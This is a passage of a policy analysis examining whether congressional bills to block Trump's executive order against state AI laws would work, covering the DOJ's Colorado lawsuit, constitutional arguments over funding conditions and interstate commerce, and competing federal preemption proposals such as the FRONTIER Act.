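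If the Markey bill had become law before April 24, Colorado could have pointed to several links between the lawsuit and the order. The order specifically criticized Colorado's law, and the Justice Department's complaint quotes the order. According to PPC Land, lawyers from the Civil Division, which is represented on the task force, signed the complaint alongside lawyers from the Civil Rights Division. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, also reads the task force's mandate as broad enough to cover an equal protection case.

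The department, however, used a power it has had for six decades. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 allows the Attorney General to join a lawsuit over equal protection after certifying that the case is "of general public importance". Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche signed that certificate on April 24. Domenico's order relied on the certificate and the 1964 law, which he said gave the government an unconditional right to join. He did not rely on Trump's executive order. The Justice Department (2026) mentioned neither the executive order nor the task force in its press release, and acted without waiting for the Commerce list.

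The Markey bill therefore probably would not have barred the filing. It could have stopped task force members from working on the case as part of their task force duties, and careful lawyers would have left out the quotation from the order. But Civil Rights Division lawyers could still have filed much the same complaint. The GUARDRAILS Act would have made little difference, because repealing the order would leave the 1964 law intact.

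The department's other known filing against a state AI law came in August, when it supported xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on "nudification" technology, which creates realistic nude images of people from ordinary pictures. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported that the department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give a court its views without becoming a party to the case. Neither bill would change the separate statute that allows the department to send lawyers to represent federal interests in any court.

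### Other ways around the bills

Both bills name only the December 2025 order, so Trump could avoid them by signing a new one with the same instructions. He signed another AI order on September 29, which made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). That order concerns terminology, but the bills also would not block a new order against state "Super Intelligence" laws.

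The wording may be narrow because Democrats wrote it quickly. A House draft of the GUARDRAILS Act is dated December 12, 2025, the day after Trump signed the order and before any agency had acted on it. The bill Representative Don Beyer introduced in March has the same operative sentence. Congress could broaden the bill to cover orders that are "substantially similar", a phrase Senator Hickenlooper used in an amendment on land conservation.

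The marijuana provision behind *McIntosh* is a stronger model. It protects state laws directly by forbidding the Justice Department to spend money on preventing states from carrying them out. A similar provision for AI laws would probably have covered the Colorado filing, whichever statute the department invoked. But it would be harder to pass, since it could stop the government from challenging a state AI law that was unconstitutional.

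Companies can also sue states without federal help. xAI has challenged AI laws in California, Colorado and Minnesota. A judge refused to block California's law on disclosing training data, and xAI appealed. In Minnesota, a judge refused on September 4 to block the nudification ban, which carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the main reason was that xAI waited almost three months after the state enacted the law to sue. The judge did not discuss whether xAI's free speech argument was likely to succeed, and xAI has appealed that decision too. A lawsuit stopped enforcement only in Colorado, where the state agreed to the pause.

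The bills also would not prevent Congress from overriding state laws itself. In June two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models." Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported that it would also require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. Leading members of both parties criticized the draft, according to the Associated Press. A law like it would override the state laws it covered even if Congress had already repealed Trump's order.

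### Whether states held back

On June 14, seven weeks after the Colorado filing, the Associated Press reported that the White House had given no indication of enforcing the order by going to court against a state AI law or by withholding money. The part about money fits the rest of the record, but the part about court is right only in a narrow sense. The department had not started its own lawsuit or publicly described the Colorado filing as the task force's work. But it had filed a complaint as a plaintiff asking a federal judge to strike down the one state law that the order criticized by name, which in practice is much of what the order asked for.

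The threats do not seem to have stopped states from legislating. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies, told the Associated Press that state lawmakers had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and that Republicans were among the sponsors. Minnesota enacted its nudification ban that spring. The Illinois legislature almost unanimously passed a bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to hire independent auditors to check whether they follow their own safety policies. Its sponsor, Democratic state senator Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed Trump's threat, saying "we're pretty independent".

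The state bills have become narrower, however. The Associated Press found lawmakers moving away from broad rules on bias and toward specific subjects such as chatbots that talk to children. Some of that change began before the order, because governors had already vetoed or blocked broader bills they considered too hard on the industry. A count of bills also cannot show how many proposals legislators softened or never wrote because they feared a lawsuit or the loss of broadband money. There is fairly good evidence that the order did not stop states from regulating AI, but much less evidence about whether it weakened the laws they passed.

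States have also used older laws that do not mention AI. On October 14, the attorneys general of eight states filed coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, under their laws against unfair and deceptive business practices. The states accuse the company of marketing its products as safe while rushing its safety testing (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*). The order directs the task force against "State AI laws", so it is harder for the federal government to challenge states that use general consumer protection laws against AI companies.

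## The arguments for and against blocking the order

The sponsors argue that Trump had no authority for much of the order and that it would leave people unprotected from AI. Defenders of the order answer that it cancels no state law, and that fifty sets of AI rules would hold American companies back. The legal objections to the funding conditions are strong, but the objections to the lawsuits are weak. The strength of the policy arguments depends a lot on which state law is in question.

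### Whether the order makes law

The sponsors argue that the president cannot override state AI laws on his own, especially after Congress twice declined to override them. Ted Lieu called "any attempt by Donald Trump to create laws through executive order" a sham in *Beyer, Matsui, Lieu, Jacobs, McClain Delaney Introduce Legislation*, the release announcing the House bill.

The Supreme Court's best-known ruling on conflicts between a president and Congress is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), which stopped President Harry Truman from seizing steel mills to prevent a strike. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a concurrence that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. Congress had rejected giving presidents the power to make such seizures five years earlier, much as the Senate rejected the AI moratorium five months before Trump signed the order.

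The counterargument is that Truman seized the steel mills, whereas Trump told lawyers to sue, officials to make lists and advisers to draft a bill. A president may generally decide which cases the Justice Department brings, and a judge then decides whether the state law survives. Congress's decision not to pass a new law also leaves existing federal powers unchanged. Even Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, a Republican critic of the order, said it "doesn't apply against the states directly", according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025).

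This reply works for the task force's lawsuits but less well for the Federal Trade Commission's proposal, to which Lieu's complaint applies much more strongly. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the commission voted 2 to 0 on July 1, 2026, to seek comment on a proposed policy statement. The proposal treats a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, told the commission that it had no authority to preempt state law. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favors AI safeguards, said earlier attempts to stretch the commission's statute "typically fail".

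### Conditions on federal money

Doris Matsui, the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee that oversees broadband, calls the order "illegal coercion" because it threatens states with lawsuits and the loss of BEAD money. She and about 80 other House Democrats made a similar argument in a November 2025 letter, before Trump signed the order. They wrote that tying broadband grants to "unrelated state concessions" on AI would punish communities and delay construction (Office of Rep. Doris Matsui, 2025).

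The Supreme Court set out the main tests for such conditions in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). Congress had withheld 5% of highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol, and the Court allowed it. Conditions must be clear, relate to the program, serve the general welfare, and not require states to violate the Constitution. The Court added that financial pressure could be great enough to amount to compulsion.

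The Supreme Court found compulsion in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012). The Affordable Care Act had threatened states that refused to expand Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes, with the loss of all their Medicaid money. That money was more than a tenth of an average state's budget, while the highway money in *South Dakota v. Dole* was less than half of one percent of South Dakota's.

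Measured against state budgets, the BEAD threat is probably not coercive. The roughly $21 billion left in the program is a one-time sum for all the states together, and they spend around $3 trillion a year. Conditions on other grants could add to the pressure, but agencies have not imposed any. The objection that AI laws have little to do with broadband is stronger. The order addresses it by directing Commerce to explain how differing state AI laws threaten BEAD networks and the AI services that depend on fast connections, but that link looks weak for a law on hiring software.

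The more serious problem is that *Dole* and *NFIB* dealt with conditions that Congress wrote. Congress created BEAD in 2021 without any condition about AI, and in 2025 the Senate removed the provision that would have added one. In 2018 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled against an earlier Trump order to withhold grants from "sanctuary" cities, which limited their cooperation with immigration officials, because Congress had not authorized the condition. It is therefore easier to defend calling the AI funding condition "illegal" than calling it "coercion".

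Defenders can point to the proviso that the BEAD condition applies only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". On this reading, the order never imposes an unlawful condition. A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., relied on such wording in 2002 to uphold an order by President George W. Bush on labor agreements for construction projects. But the Ninth Circuit refused to uphold the sanctuary-city order on the basis of similar wording, because that would have contradicted the order's plain instructions to officials. The proviso also offers little help to a state deciding now whether to pass an AI law, since the state cannot know how much federal officials will think federal law allows them to do.

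### Interstate commerce

The order claims that state AI laws sometimes "impermissibly regulate beyond State borders". A developer usually trains one model for the whole country and cannot easily build a separate version for each state, so a rule in California may determine what people in Ohio can use. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce. Under a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause, the Supreme Court reads that grant as also limiting state laws when Congress has not acted.

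*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) works against the administration. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. Almost all pork sold there came from other states, so the law forced farmers elsewhere to rebuild their barns. The producers admitted that it treated Californian and outside farmers alike, but argued that state laws with such effects beyond their borders are nearly always unconstitutional. All nine justices rejected that rule. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the producers were free to ask Congress for a national standard.

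A state AI law is not invalid merely because it affects developers elsewhere. Challengers who win usually do so by showing that the state favors its own companies. Jed Stiglitz, who directs Cornell University's Center for Law and AI, told Axios that it was "difficult" to see discrimination as the purpose of laws about public safety, consumer protection and bias.

The administration still has some arguments based on interstate commerce. Courts can strike down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. Six justices in *Ross* kept that test, and five thought the producers had plausibly claimed a substantial burden. The producers lost partly because Justice Amy Coney Barrett, one of those five, saw no way for a judge to weigh money against the moral value of treating pigs better. A judge might find it easier to weigh the cost of an AI reporting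 rule against its safety benefits. A law would be even easier to challenge if it tried to control the out-of-state training of a model that was never offered in the state. But these are arguments against particular laws, and the Justice Department did not make a commerce claim even in the Colorado case.

### Safety and the cost of fifty rulebooks

Supporters of the bills argue that AI is already hurting people, and that states have passed laws to protect them while Congress has passed almost none. Matsui's letter cites several suicides that AI chatbots encouraged, including that of 16-year-old Adam Raine. Utah requires businesses to disclose some uses of generative AI, and in 2025 it added rules for mental-health chatbots. Texas bars the development of AI that encourages suicide, violence or crime, according to a March article in the Daily Herald. Both states have Republican governors and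 legislatures.

The claim that there are no federal protections is slightly overstated. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in 2025, covers sexual deepfakes, and older laws on fraud and discrimination also apply to AI. The claim is close to accurate for catastrophic risks from the most powerful models. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The largest of these developers must publish how they assess and limit risks such as mass casualties, and must report serious safety incidents. SB 315 also requires outside audits. No federal statute imposes any of these requirements. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the three laws, notes that a June 2026 executive order set up voluntary federal testing of frontier models.

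The administration argues that start-ups cannot afford to follow fifty rulebooks, and that the United States will lose ground to China if its companies have to. The R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* supports a single standard on these grounds. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, cites "significant compliance burdens" in *An America First Federal AI Framework* but does not estimate them.

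Without a cost estimate, the state laws are the best evidence, and the frontier laws are a poor example of the problem. Few start-ups train models large enough to be covered, and the heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. California gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, but a company that reports within 72 hours meets all three states' deadlines. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, and OpenAI and Meta welcomed it, according to Matsui's letter. These reactions are hard to reconcile with the claim that the law cripples the companies competing with China, although OpenAI liked it partly as a step toward "harmonization" with federal rules.

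The argument that state AI laws are a burden is stronger against Colorado's original law, which also covered ordinary employers and lenders. But EPIC complained that the replacement Polis signed on May 14 dropped "many important safety and testing requirements".

The America First Policy Institute wants federal action to target only "the most egregious state excesses", and praises Utah and Arkansas for their laws on transparency and child safety. Trump's order is less careful, because it does not limit the task force or the Commerce list to such excesses. The bills also fail to distinguish between state laws, and would shield a badly written one from the order as fully as a good one.

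### What a bill would add if the courts are going to act

An obvious objection to Markey's bill is that it would be unnecessary if the courts struck down the order. When introducing the bill, the senator said, "I am confident that the courts will strike down Trump's illegal power grab," but added that Congress still had a responsibility to assert its authority.

A statute could stop the whole order in every state at once, which courts cannot do quickly. A judge usually waits for an agency to act before ruling, and Commerce has not issued the list or the BEAD notice that a state would want to challenge. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court also limited judges' power to block a federal policy for people who did not sue, so a state that won might protect only itself. A statute would also spare state legislators from guessing whether a bill might cost their state broadband money.

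Speed is a weaker argument for the bills, because a single judge can block an agency's action, while a bill has to survive a veto. If judges accepted the administration's constitutional theories, neither bill would help much, because companies could use the same theories in their own lawsuits. The bills would be most useful while the law is unsettled, because the government can then influence states with threats, without having to win in court. But there is little evidence that states have held back on AI laws, so the benefit may be modest.

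### A national standard

Most sponsors of the bills do not oppose federal AI rules. Brian Schatz wants states to act "in the meantime". Colorado's Democratic senator Michael Bennet took the same position in *Bennet Statement on President Trump's Executive Order Blocking State-Level AI Laws* (2025). Lieu goes furthest, saying that Congress "has the responsibility to establish a national framework for AI" and that he would welcome the administration's help. The sponsors have not agreed on how much state law such a framework should displace.

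The White House responded on March 20 with its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The framework asks Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to bar states from regulating AI development, which it calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon". It would also stop states from punishing developers for what other people do with their models. It proposes some protections for children but no safety duties for frontier developers, and it opposes any new federal body to write AI rules. Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* (2026) judged that anything like it would be "incredibly hard" to pass, even with Republicans in control.

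Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had signed Matsui's letter against a moratorium in November 2025. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat to back a preemption bill. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities, persuaded Trahan to work with him. Their June 4 draft, the Great American AI Act, would ban state laws about model development for three years. In exchange, large developers would have to publish safety plans, report incidents and hire licensed auditors, with penalties of up to $1 million a day.

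The draft would have displaced the strongest state safety laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cites a document from Trahan's office that lists the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as "federalized", and says that the draft would also displace California's rule on disclosing training data. But the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that the Illinois law would survive. Other laws would be harder to classify. For example, a state could still regulate how companies offer chatbots, but perhaps not require companies to train them differently.

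Lieu rejected the draft. He co-chairs a House Democratic commission on AI with Valerie Foushee, another cosponsor of the GUARDRAILS Act, and Josh Gottheimer. The commission said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment", according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. Brad Carson, head of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that it turned a minimum standard for state law into "a federal ceiling". Two union presidents gave it a "hard no", and the industry group NetChoice disliked the audits. On June 16, more than 200 state legislators, 98 of them Republicans, asked Congress to drop the preemption clause, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

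Obernolte and Trahan came back on July 23 with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925).

| | White House framework | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | March 20, 2026 | June 4, 2026 | July 23, 2026 |
| State rules it would override | Rules on AI development, and others that impose "undue burdens" | Rules specifically on model development, for three years | New duties for developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
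| State rules it would keep | General laws, including on children, fraud and consumers; zoning; the state's own use of AI | General laws; rules on deployment and use | General laws; rules for deployers and users; protections for minors; the state's own use of AI |
| Federal duties on catastrophic risk | None | Safety plans, incident reports, audits | The same, plus emergency orders to suspend a dangerous model |

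The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as examples of what the clause targets, although those laws already exist and the clause says "new". The change still won over some skeptics. Nat Purser of AVERI, a policy group, had criticized the June draft but called the new bill "the strongest ai safety proposal to date", in a statement that Capitol Releases published.

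In June, the White House was seeking other votes for preemption by negotiating to pair it with the Kids Online Safety Act, federal age checks and the NO FAKES Act, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026). The NO FAKES Act would protect people from AI copies of their voice and likeness. The proposed deal included safeguards for children and performers but did not address the Democrats' complaint about catastrophic risk. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the administration had also been skeptical of strict requirements for AI companies.

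Neither the framework nor the Obernolte-Trahan plan has become law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and a referral to two committees. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but the House had not voted on any of them by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). On November 19 Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which the federal bill would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. This answers Carson's objection about a ceiling, but it also removes much of what the industry and the White House wanted from a federal law, because California could still set stricter rules. Axios had predicted in June that a Democratic House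 would probably start from the party's own framework instead of Trahan's bipartisan deal.

### Republican critics

Republican dissent has focused more on federal preemption in general than on repealing this order. Representative Chip Roy of Texas, one of the most conservative members of the House, called preemption a "non-starter" in June, when the Obernolte-Trahan draft was under discussion. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who forced the vote against the 2025 moratorium, wrote her own national AI bill. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, it broadly follows the White House's priorities but differs on copyright and developers' liability.

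None of these positions requires supporting the Markey bill or the GUARDRAILS Act. Roy can oppose preemption by voting against it when a bill reaches the floor. Blackburn wants Congress to replace the order with a statute, not just cancel it. DeSantis has no vote in Congress and sees little in the order to repeal. He said he was "not concerned" about it and expected Florida to win if the Justice Department sued.

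The sponsors also did little to make Republicans comfortable joining them, even those who agreed with the bill's text. In the press release for the House bill, Matsui accused Republicans of repeatedly trying to strip states of their powers, and Sara Jacobs attacked "Donald Trump's corruption".
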